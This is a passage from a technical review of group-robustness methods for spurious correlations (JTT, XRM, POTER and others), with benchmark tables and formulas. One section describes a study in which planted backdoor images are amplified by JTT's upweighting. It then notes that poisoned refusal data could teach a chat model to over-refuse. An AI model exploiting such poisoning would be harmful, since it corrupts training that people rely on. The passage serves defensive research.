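This argument holds only if JTT, like EIIL, stops training its first model before the model memorizes the minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced this memorization to a small set of neurons. These neurons strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but barely affect accuracy on majority examples, and what they store doesn't carry over to new minority examples.

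Liu and colleagues trained the first model on Waterbirds for 60 epochs, but they also slowed its learning. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one they chose for ERM, and its penalty on large parameters was 10,000 times as strong. When they varied the stopping point between 20 and 100 epochs, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 and fell on either side. A model stopped too soon has probably not learned even the background reliably, so its mistakes are less informative.

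This makes the first stage a weak point. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* that the second stage fails if the first does, and that both JTT and EIIL add settings that must be retuned for every dataset. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train a network on one part of the data and then retrain only its last layer on another part, which the network cannot have memorized. This avoids guessing groups from mistakes, but the second part needs group labels.

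### Two methods that keep updating the weights

Nam, Cha and colleagues had already used one model's mistakes to train another in *Learning from Failure* (2020). Their method, LfF, deliberately strengthens the first model's bias instead of stopping it early, and it trains both models at the same time. The biased model $f_B$ uses a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}(x,y) = \frac{1 - f_B(y \mid x)^q}{q}$$

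Here $f_B(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $f_B(y \mid x)^q$. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence therefore count for more, and those it finds hard count for less, so it settles on whatever pattern is easiest. The second model, $f_D$, trains on the same examples with weights

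$$W(x,y) = \frac{\log f_B(y \mid x)}{\log f_B(y \mid x) + \log f_D(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the biased model assigns a probability of 10% to the correct label for a waterbird on land, and the second model assigns 50%. The weight is then 0.77. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 95% and 80%, the weight is 0.19. These weights change throughout training as both models change.

CVaR DRO uses a single model and concentrates on whatever it currently finds hardest. The name combines distributionally robust optimization with conditional value at risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases. For a chosen share $\alpha$ of the $n$ training examples, the method minimizes

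$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_i q_i = 1$$

Since no example can have a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$, the maximum is the average loss over the hardest $\alpha n$ examples. No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than this, so CVaR DRO lowers an upper bound on the worst such group's loss without using group labels. The bound may be far above any group's actual loss, however, because the hardest examples need not have anything in common.

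### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the methods by worst-group accuracy and tuned each one using a validation set with group labels. This tuning probably explains why ERM does better on Waterbirds in their results than in the original study.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
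| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses training group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO across four datasets, but the results vary considerably: 48% on MultiNLI, 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

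JTT also lowers average accuracy, by a mean of 4.2 points across four datasets: from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA, from 82.4% to 78.6% on MultiNLI and from 92.6% to 91.1% on CivilComments. On CelebA, group DRO reached a higher worst-group accuracy than JTT with an average accuracy of 92.9%, so part of JTT's loss there comes from training without group labels.

JTT and CVaR DRO both give extra weight to examples with high loss, yet their results differ widely. Liu and colleagues looked at which examples CVaR DRO selected during training. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up between about 1% and 10% of the selected examples, and at some points as little as 20% of that group was selected. Focusing on a group lowers its loss, so the group drops out of the selection and the model can get worse at it again. On CelebA, the worst group made up a slightly larger share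 of the selection than of JTT's error set, but the best value of $\alpha$ was so small that the selection included only 13% of that group.

Liu and colleagues then made JTT behave more like CVaR DRO by recomputing the error set from the second model's own mistakes every few epochs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% with a fixed error set to 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10 epochs and 72.1% when they did so every 20. Recomputing every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%. Frequent updates therefore hurt accuracy, while occasional ones do not and may help slightly. They tested this on only one dataset and leave the reason for the effect as an open question.

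### Inside the error set

On Waterbirds, the error set contains 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land (recall), but only 19.1% of the error set belongs to that group (precision). The group has 56 training images, so the error set must contain 49 of them and about 257 images in all.

Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. Combining these figures with the group sizes that Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) list in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* gives the number of examples from each group in the second model's training data. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

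| Group | Training images | Share before upweighting | Images in error set | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 4 | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 136 | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 68 | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 49 | 16.2% |

With a factor of 100, the 49 waterbirds on land in the error set count as 4,900 images, and the 7 that the first model got right still count once each. The total grows from 4,795 to about 30,200, so the group's share rises from 1.2% to about 16%. In general, a group with share $s$ and recall $r$, in a dataset where the error set has share $e$, ends up with the share

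$$s' = \frac{s\,\big(1 + (\lambda-1)\,r\big)}{1 + (\lambda-1)\,e}$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches the precision, $sr/e$, so no value of $\lambda$ could make waterbirds on land more than 19.1% of the data.

Upweighting also makes the background nearly useless for predicting the label. A model that judges only by background is right on 95% of the original training images. On the upweighted data it would be right about 61% of the time, less than the 64% a model would get by always answering "waterbird".

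More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model gets them wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Using true group labels to upweight only the two groups whose background disagrees with their label gave 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for JTT. The same comparison on CelebA gave 57.2%, against 81.1% for JTT. About three quarters of JTT's error set on CelebA consists of blond women, who are not the worst group. JTT thus corrects both the link between label and background and the unequal numbers of the two labels, and much of its benefit comes from correcting the second.

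The error set supplies a better mixture of groups, but its images are not especially informative examples of those groups. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. Accuracy fell significantly when Liu and colleagues instead replaced the images whose background matched the label with random images that also matched. Most images of that kind are landbirds on land, so this swap removed most of the extra waterbirds.

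This may be why low precision does so little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) found the same on Waterbirds using a different way of flagging images. Its method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper suggests that upweighting a majority image does little harm when the model already classifies it correctly. The result comes from a single run on one dataset.

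The results on text datasets are weaker evidence that JTT finds hidden groups. On CivilComments, toxic comments that mention any of the eight listed identities are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments that mention them are less than a tenth as common. The recall figures imply that the first model classified about 96% of those toxic comments as non-toxic. Its error set is therefore nearly the same as the toxic class, much as with the constant classifier that Creager and colleagues ended up with on the same data.

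On MultiNLI, the worst group is neutral sentence pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word. The error set has a recall of 67.1% and a precision of 2.2% for this group, so it contains about 30% of the training data. Most of these pairs must be hard for other reasons. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 6 raises the worst group's share of the training data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. MultiNLI is also the dataset where JTT closes the smallest part of the gap to group DRO.

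### Mislabelled examples

Difficult examples mostly dilute the error set, but mislabelled ones can reverse its effect. Suppose an annotator marks a landbird on land as a waterbird. A reasonably good first model will predict "landbird", which counts as a mistake, and JTT will repeat the image 100 times with the wrong label.

Suppose 20% of the Waterbirds labels are flipped at random, and the first model still makes the same predictions as before. About 206 of its 257 original mistakes keep their labels and stay in the error set. About 908 of the 4,538 images it classified correctly now have wrong labels, so they enter the error set too. Upweighting the error set by 100 makes about 79% of the second model's training labels wrong.

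*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports this test. With 20% of labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 13.5%, so the second model had largely learned to swap the two classes. The calculation overstates the damage at 10% noise, where it gives 63% wrong labels but average accuracy was still 67.0%. Worst-group accuracy at that level was 56.5%, already below ERM's 64.8%. LfF held up on Waterbirds, but on CelebA its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with 10% noise.

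Most of these experiments used artificial noise, but Oh and colleagues also predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the laboratory measurements are already noisy. Upweighting the examples with the largest errors, as JTT does, raised the worst group's mean squared error on one dataset from 0.860 to 1.196.

Label noise does less harm when it is unrelated to the spurious feature. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, yet JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% there in Jo and colleagues' comparison, against 3.4% for ERM. The colour in that dataset follows the recorded label even when it is wrong, so the mistakes of a first model that relies only on colour contain no more wrong labels than the rest of the data. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a flipped label usually disagrees with the background, so a mislabelled majority image looks like a minority one.

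Wrong labels can also be deliberate. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave JTT data in which an attacker had planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained model misclassify images containing it. The planted images had wrong labels and made up 1% of the training set. On Waterbirds, JTT's error set included 98.5% of the planted images, compared with 94.6% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, adding the pattern to images that the final model had classified correctly made it misclassify them 97.7% of the time. This fell to 0.3% when the researchers removed the planted images from the error set by hand, so that each appeared only once in the training data.

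They also prove that under certain assumptions no threshold on the loss can avoid this. Suppose the first model gives the correct label an average probability of 98% in its easiest group. If an attacker flips the labels of examples from that group, the average probability of the recorded label falls to 2%. As long as the model gives the correct label more than 2% on average in every genuine group, including the rarest, the mislabelled examples will be harder for it than any of those groups. If the probabilities also vary little within each group, a mislabelled example will almost always have a higher loss than a genuine one. The same argument applies to labels flipped by honest mistake.

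Defences against planted data have the reverse problem. One of them, EPIc, discards training images that look like outliers, and it discarded most waterbirds on land along with the planted images. On a CelebA sample, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from discarding the rare group.

Both problems would be serious for refusal data. JTT would treat a harmless prompt wrongly marked for refusal the same way as a jailbreak that the first model missed, and repeating that prompt in training would teach the second model to over-refuse. Anyone who could add prompts with labels of their choice to the training data could cause this deliberately.

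### Proposed remedies

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that making the first model robust to label noise doesn't keep mislabeled examples out of the error set. Such a model predicts the correct label for a mislabeled example, and because that differs from the given label, the example is counted as an error.

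Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels first, giving each example the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a trained network. A method called RAD then collects the mistakes and retrains the last layer. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 19.5% to 86.9%, but the network that supplied the features had trained on clean labels. In Jo and colleagues' tests, where noise affected every stage, the same method (KNN-RAD) reached 68.9%. The method also depends on most neighbours having correct labels. When Jo and colleagues confined the noise to the two minority groups and increased it from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%.

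Oh and colleagues instead select the examples that the first model is most uncertain about. Uncertainty depends on the model's output, not the recorded label, so flipping a label doesn't directly change which examples they select. Their method, END, stays near 82% on Waterbirds at every noise level they tried. However, a strongly biased model may be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, and END would then miss it. To prevent this, they penalize overconfidence and average the predictions of several versions of the model. Minority images still made up at most 30% of the selection.

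More recent work judges examples by their similarity to a trusted set. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares the training images with minority-group images from the validation set. It uses optimal transport, which measures how far the points in one collection must move to turn it into another. The points are features from a network that has never trained on the task, and images are matched only with others that have the same recorded label. Each training image $i$ gets a score $f_i$ that is higher the more the image adds to the total distance. Its weight in training is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. For example, a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" is far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight.

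With clean labels, POTER's average weights make waterbirds on land about 12% of the weighted training data and landbirds on water about 24%, close to JTT's mixture. With noisy labels, POTER keeps most of its accuracy, as the table of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shows. The two studies used different set-ups, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Tested by | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
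|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO's decline shows that correct group labels alone don't protect against noise, because it too concentrates on high losses.

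*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a related method that weights examples by their estimated effect on a small set with group labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were corrupted, as long as the small set was of good quality. The paper concludes that someone with a limited labelling budget should spend more of it on the small set.

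Both methods handle noise well because someone has already identified the groups and collected clean examples of them. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Jo and colleagues say that coping with a group missing from the validation set remains an open problem.

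## Removing the labelled validation set: cross-risk minimization

JTT needs no group labels for its training data, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This required them to know which validation images showed waterbirds on land, so they had already identified the group that the method was supposed to find. Cross-risk minimization (XRM) is designed to remove this requirement by inferring groups for both the training and validation data.

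### What the validation labels contribute

Liu and colleagues chose the settings of three methods twice, once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
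| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When their settings were chosen by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than the ERM model in the same study (72.6% and 47.2%), although ERM's settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy usually led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, which let a network memorize its rare images.

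Very few labelled examples can be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the set (993 images). A random sample of 119 Waterbirds images would contain about 13 waterbirds on land, and one of 993 CelebA images would contain about 9 blond men. Jo and colleagues report that POTER, the optimal transport method, reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images.

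So labelling takes little work once somebody knows what to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what to label is harder, since a practitioner has to be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups around it. The equivalent for a chat model would require a dozen examples of an attack class that nobody has thought of.

Many recent methods still depend on these labels. *ProME* (2026) builds environments without group labels for the training data, but uses a group-labelled validation set to repair and tune the final classifier and to select a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every model in its comparison by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels, to compare all methods on equal terms. Published scores for "label-free" methods can therefore be higher than a user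 without labels would get.

### Two networks and each other's mistakes

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of knowing when to stop training the first model. In the paper's Waterbirds experiments, earlier ways of finding groups led to a worst-group accuracy of 79% if this training stopped at exactly the right time, and 68% if it did not. XRM avoids the problem by judging each training example with a network that has not trained on it.

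The algorithm splits the training data at random into two halves and trains network A on one and network B on the other. A may memorize a rare image in its own half, but not one in B's half. If A misclassifies an image from B's half, the patterns it has learned do not fit that image.

Ordinary training would still produce too few mistakes. An ERM model gets more than half of the worst Waterbirds group right, so many rare images would end up in the same environment as the majority. XRM therefore makes both networks more biased. At every training step, each network predicts the labels of the other's half, and the algorithm sometimes replaces an example's label with that prediction. If there are $C$ classes and the network gives its predicted class a probability of $p$, the chance of replacement is

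$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

This is 0 when the network gives every class equal probability and 1 when it gives one class probability 1. With two classes it simplifies to $2p-1$. If the prediction matches the current label, replacing the label changes nothing.

Suppose a waterbird on land belongs to B's half, and A gives the label "landbird" a probability of 90%. The image's label then changes to "landbird" with probability $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$. If A's probability were 55%, the chance would be 0.1. The algorithm draws again at every step, so if A stayed at 90%, the original label would have a $0.2^3 = 0.008$ chance of lasting three steps.

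After the flip, B trains on an image of a waterbird on land with the label "landbird". The label now agrees with the background, so B learns to rely more on the background. That makes B more confident in its mistakes on A's half, so more labels flip there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Ideally, both networks end up classifying every majority example correctly and every minority example wrongly.

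A test on composite images suggests that the flipping works as intended. The researchers joined a digit to a garment in each image. The garment always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 99% of training images. When they blanked out the digit, the XRM network's outputs hardly varied from image to image, so it had learned almost nothing about garments. An ERM network had learned to use the garments to some extent.

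XRM also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate. Pezeshki and colleagues try ten combinations and count how many labels differ from the originals at the end of training. They keep the combination with the most flips, ignoring runs in which the networks misclassify an entire class. Each flip comes from a confident mistake on an example the network had not trained on, so the count measures bias without group labels. On Waterbirds, almost all flips occurred in the two smallest groups, and settings that produced more flips generally led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final model.

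Finally, the algorithm compares both networks' predictions with the original labels:

$$e(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_A(x) \neq y \text{ or } f_B(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One mistake is enough because a network may have memorized the examples in its own half. Neither network has trained on the validation examples, so the same rule can sort those too. Each combination of a class and an inferred environment becomes a group, which gives four groups in a two-class task. The researchers then train a model on these groups with group DRO and use the inferred validation groups to choose its settings. They use human group labels only to measure the final model's accuracy on test data.

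One run of XRM takes about as much compute as one ERM run, so trying ten combinations of settings takes about ten times as much. On Waterbirds, one XRM run took 10 minutes, while one run of a rival method, Learning to Split, took about 20 hours on the same kind of processor.

### Benchmark results

Pezeshki and colleagues trained models with group DRO using three kinds of groups: the class labels alone, XRM's inferred groups and the original human-annotated groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

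| Dataset | Class labels alone | XRM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Average given in the paper | 67.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% |

The rows for class labels and human-labelled groups actually average 67.7% and 80.5%, but these differ too little from the stated averages to matter. Inferred groups did about as well as human-labelled ones on all four datasets.

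JTT averaged 58.9% without group labels, below ERM's 63.9%. The second-best method in that setting is Bias Amplification (BAM), at 79.8% in the table from Pezeshki and colleagues, although they describe JTT as second-best. BAM also exaggerates a first model's bias and upweights its mistakes, and it selects the settings for which accuracy differs least between classes. XRM therefore leads the next-best method by 0.6 points, rather than the 21.5 points by which it leads JTT, and BAM did better than XRM on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

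XRM had its largest advantage over human groups on Colored MNIST, where group DRO scored 10.1% with the supplied environments and 69.7% with XRM's. Group DRO still relies on colour when it uses the supplied environments, whereas XRM separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label. Across all seven datasets, XRM averaged 78.1% and human groups 70.1%, but without Colored MNIST the human groups would be slightly ahead, at 80.1% to 79.5%.

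The inferred groups are less reliable with training methods other than group DRO. Subsampling, a simple alternative, discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On CivilComments, it reached 71.1% with human groups, 65.4% with class labels and only 44.6% with XRM's groups. The paper doesn't explain this failure. One possible reason is that XRM's smallest group, which makes up a quarter of the data after subsampling, consists mostly of strange or mislabelled comments.

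On MultiNLI, Group DRO with XRM's groups raised worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points, from 82.1% to 75.8%. Group DRO with human groups had an average accuracy of 80.6%.

Mislabelled examples are a risk here as well. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but takes each network's confident mistakes on the other half as signs of noisy labels. XRM takes them as signs of a minority group, and the mistake alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. XRM also assumes that the feature a network learns most easily is the spurious one, and it does worse than ERM on altered versions of Colored MNIST where colour is the feature worth keeping.

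### Patterns that nobody had labelled

All these benchmarks have known groups. Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, which has no group labels. Among images the networks had not trained on, the planes they classified correctly were typically in blue sky and the deer in green landscapes, while the ones they got wrong appeared in less typical scenes. XRM had apparently picked out background colour as a shortcut. This is closer to finding an unlisted failure than anything on Waterbirds, but it is based on a few sample images, and they did not measure how much the background affects accuracy.

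The environments XRM infers can be useful without matching human categories. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of subject in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Pezeshki and colleagues withheld one style at a time for testing and let XRM divide the rest. When they withheld photographs, the split followed style quite closely for houses but not at all for dogs. They trained a model on the environments with CORAL, a method that makes a network's features statistically similar across environments. Accuracy on the hardest withheld style was 77.3% with XRM's environments, 77.7% with the human categories and 71.6% with random environments. ERM reached 72.6%.

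In this kind of test, the training data contain no examples of the withheld environment, so the test resembles a new attack class more closely than Waterbirds does. The benefits are also smaller. Across five such datasets, XRM's environments raised accuracy in the worst withheld environment by 1.3 to 4.8 points over ERM. Human-labelled environments raised it by 0.2 to 5.2 points, so errors in XRM's inferred environments do not seem to be the main limit on the gains.

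### Evidential Alignment and balanced validation data

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, present another method that uses no group labels for training or validation. Evidential Alignment starts from an ERM network and retrains only the last layer on half of the validation set. It uses the other half to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only ordinary class labels.

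The last layer first learns to output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If $S$ is the sum of these parameters, the expected probability of class $k$ and the model's uncertainty are

$$\mathbb{E}[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

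Two predictions can then have the same probability but different uncertainty. With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives a probability of $9/10$ and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 17 and 1 gives the same probability, $18/20$, and an uncertainty of 0.1.

The layer then trains again on the same half of the validation set, with equal numbers from each class. Correctly classified examples have a weight of 1, and misclassified ones have a weight of $u$. Since $S$ is never smaller than $K$, $u$ is at most 1, so under the published formula a mistake never counts more than a correct prediction, although Ye and colleagues describe the method as upweighting mistakes in proportion to uncertainty. Confident mistakes count least, which is the reverse of JTT. This should limit the harm from mislabelled examples, but it means that any benefit to the rare groups cannot come from extra weight on mistakes.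 More likely causes are balancing the classes and retraining on data the network has not memorized.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. A simpler explanation for the Waterbirds score is that the dataset's validation set balances the backgrounds within each class, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background therefore doesn't help predict the label there, and retraining on these images discourages the network from using it. The algorithm needed no group labels, but whoever assembled the validation set knew that backgrounds mattered. When only a tenth of the set was used for retraining, accuracy fell to 83.0%.

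In the other three datasets, the validation set has nearly the same group proportions as the training set, so the results on them are better evidence. Evidential Alignment scored 4.7 points below group DRO with XRM's groups on CelebA and 2.4 points above it on MultiNLI. The CivilComments scores are hard to compare across the two studies because ERM's worst-group accuracy is 57.4% in one and 67.2% in the other.

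Jo and colleagues report a similar result for POTER. They ignored the group labels in the Waterbirds validation set, compared the training images with the whole set, and chose settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version. They conclude that group labels may be unnecessary if the validation data are representative of the test data. For a chat model, a large sample of real conversations with correct refusal labels might work as the validation set, if the unlisted attacks are common enough in it to affect the choice of settings.

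### Changes within a minority group

Even correct groups may not be enough, because the examples within a group can change. The training data may contain many role-play jailbreaks, but later role-play prompts may look quite different. Group DRO allows for changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that a group's training examples represent its later ones.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this assumption by changing only the minority group. In its version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% on the altered one. Another method, PDE, begins training on a small group-balanced set and gradually adds more data. Its worst-group accuracy fell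 from 91.0% to 56.3%. Both methods had correct human group labels for all the training data, so errors in finding the groups did not cause these drops.

The damage depends on the kind of change. In an altered Waterbirds, the training set's waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, and the test set's were all seabirds, such as gulls. This change of species lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The researchers measured the 94.1% on the original dataset after correcting its labels, which had marked three species of landbird as waterbirds. Before the correction, group DRO scored 90.6% on the original, so a comparison with that figure would hide the drop.

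Their remedy is to train against small changes to each example's features as well as against the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z', y; \theta) \,\Big|\, g\Big]$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer, $z'$ is an altered version of it, and $\epsilon$ sets how large the alterations can be. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_g}$ allows larger alterations in smaller groups, whose few training examples are less likely to be representative. On Waterbirds, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times the limit for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This method scored 72.1% on the altered CelebA, better than group DRO but 18.3 points below its own score on the original.

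Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, extended these tests to XRM. They made the same change to CelebA and rotated the minority digits in Colored MNIST by 90 degrees. In CivilComments, they changed the group of toxic comments that mention Black people so that all of its test comments, but none of its training comments, also mentioned white people. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the altered datasets.

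| Method | Group labels for training | Colored MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| XRM | None | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| Group DRO | All examples | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Bi-PG-DRO | A small sample | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

XRM did much better than ERM on the two image datasets but worse on CivilComments. Group DRO with full human labels also failed to beat ERM there. Much of the problem therefore comes from training on an unrepresentative group rather than from how XRM finds that group.

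Shen and colleagues' own method, Bi-PG-DRO, gives each training example a probability of belonging to each group. It adjusts these probabilities and the network's features to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. It had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods in every test, although its average accuracy on CivilComments was 83.6%, against 89.6% for XRM. But it uses group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data, so someone must again name the groups beforehand.

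## Why inputs and labels alone cannot identify the right groups

EIIL, JTT and XRM all work from inputs and labels, with no record of which environment an example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that invariant features cannot be identified from inputs and labels alone. Two processes can produce exactly the same inputs and labels and still have different invariant features, so a method that picks the right feature for one picks the wrong feature for the other. Any method that succeeds must rely on an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

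### Two explanations for the same data

The proof is easiest to follow in a small example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$. Each is 0 or 1, and the two values of $Y$ are equally common. We can then describe the pooled training data by how often each feature agrees with the label.

| $X_1$ and the label | $X_2$ and the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 0.6375 |
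| Agree | Disagree | 0.1125 |
| Disagree | Agree | 0.2125 |
| Disagree | Disagree | 0.0375 |

$X_1$ agrees with the label in 0.6375 + 0.1125 = 75% of examples, and $X_2$ agrees with it in 0.6375 + 0.2125 = 85%.

One process that produces this table starts with $X_1$. The label copies $X_1$ 75% of the time in every environment. $X_2$ then copies the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of the same size, which makes 85% overall. The copying errors are independent, so the shares are products:

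$$0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375, \quad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$$

Here $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ is spurious.

Another process starts with $X_2$. The label copies $X_2$ 85% of the time in every environment. $X_1$ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. The four products are the same, but now $X_2$ is invariant and $X_1$ is spurious.

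Anyone who knew the environments could tell the two processes apart by checking which feature's agreement with the label stays constant across them. Pooling the environments leaves only the averages, 75% and 85%, which are the same for both processes. More data would make the estimates of the four shares more precise, but neither more data nor a larger network would help to choose between the two processes.

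The choice matters once the spurious correlation changes. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test time, as colour does in Colored MNIST. A model that uses $X_1$ is right 75% of the time if the first process generated the data and 10% of the time if the second did. A model that uses $X_2$ is right 10% and 85% of the time, respectively. Picking one of the features at random for each example gives 42.5% and 47.5%, both worse than guessing the label by coin toss.

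### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 extends the example to almost any dataset. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features, which Lin and colleagues define as the direct causes of the label, and let $X_s$ be the spurious ones. Under a minor technical condition, there is another pair, $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels when combined with some random noise. The new "invariant" set $X'_v$ includes at least one spurious feature.

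The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order, including

$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\; P(y \mid x_s)\; P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$$

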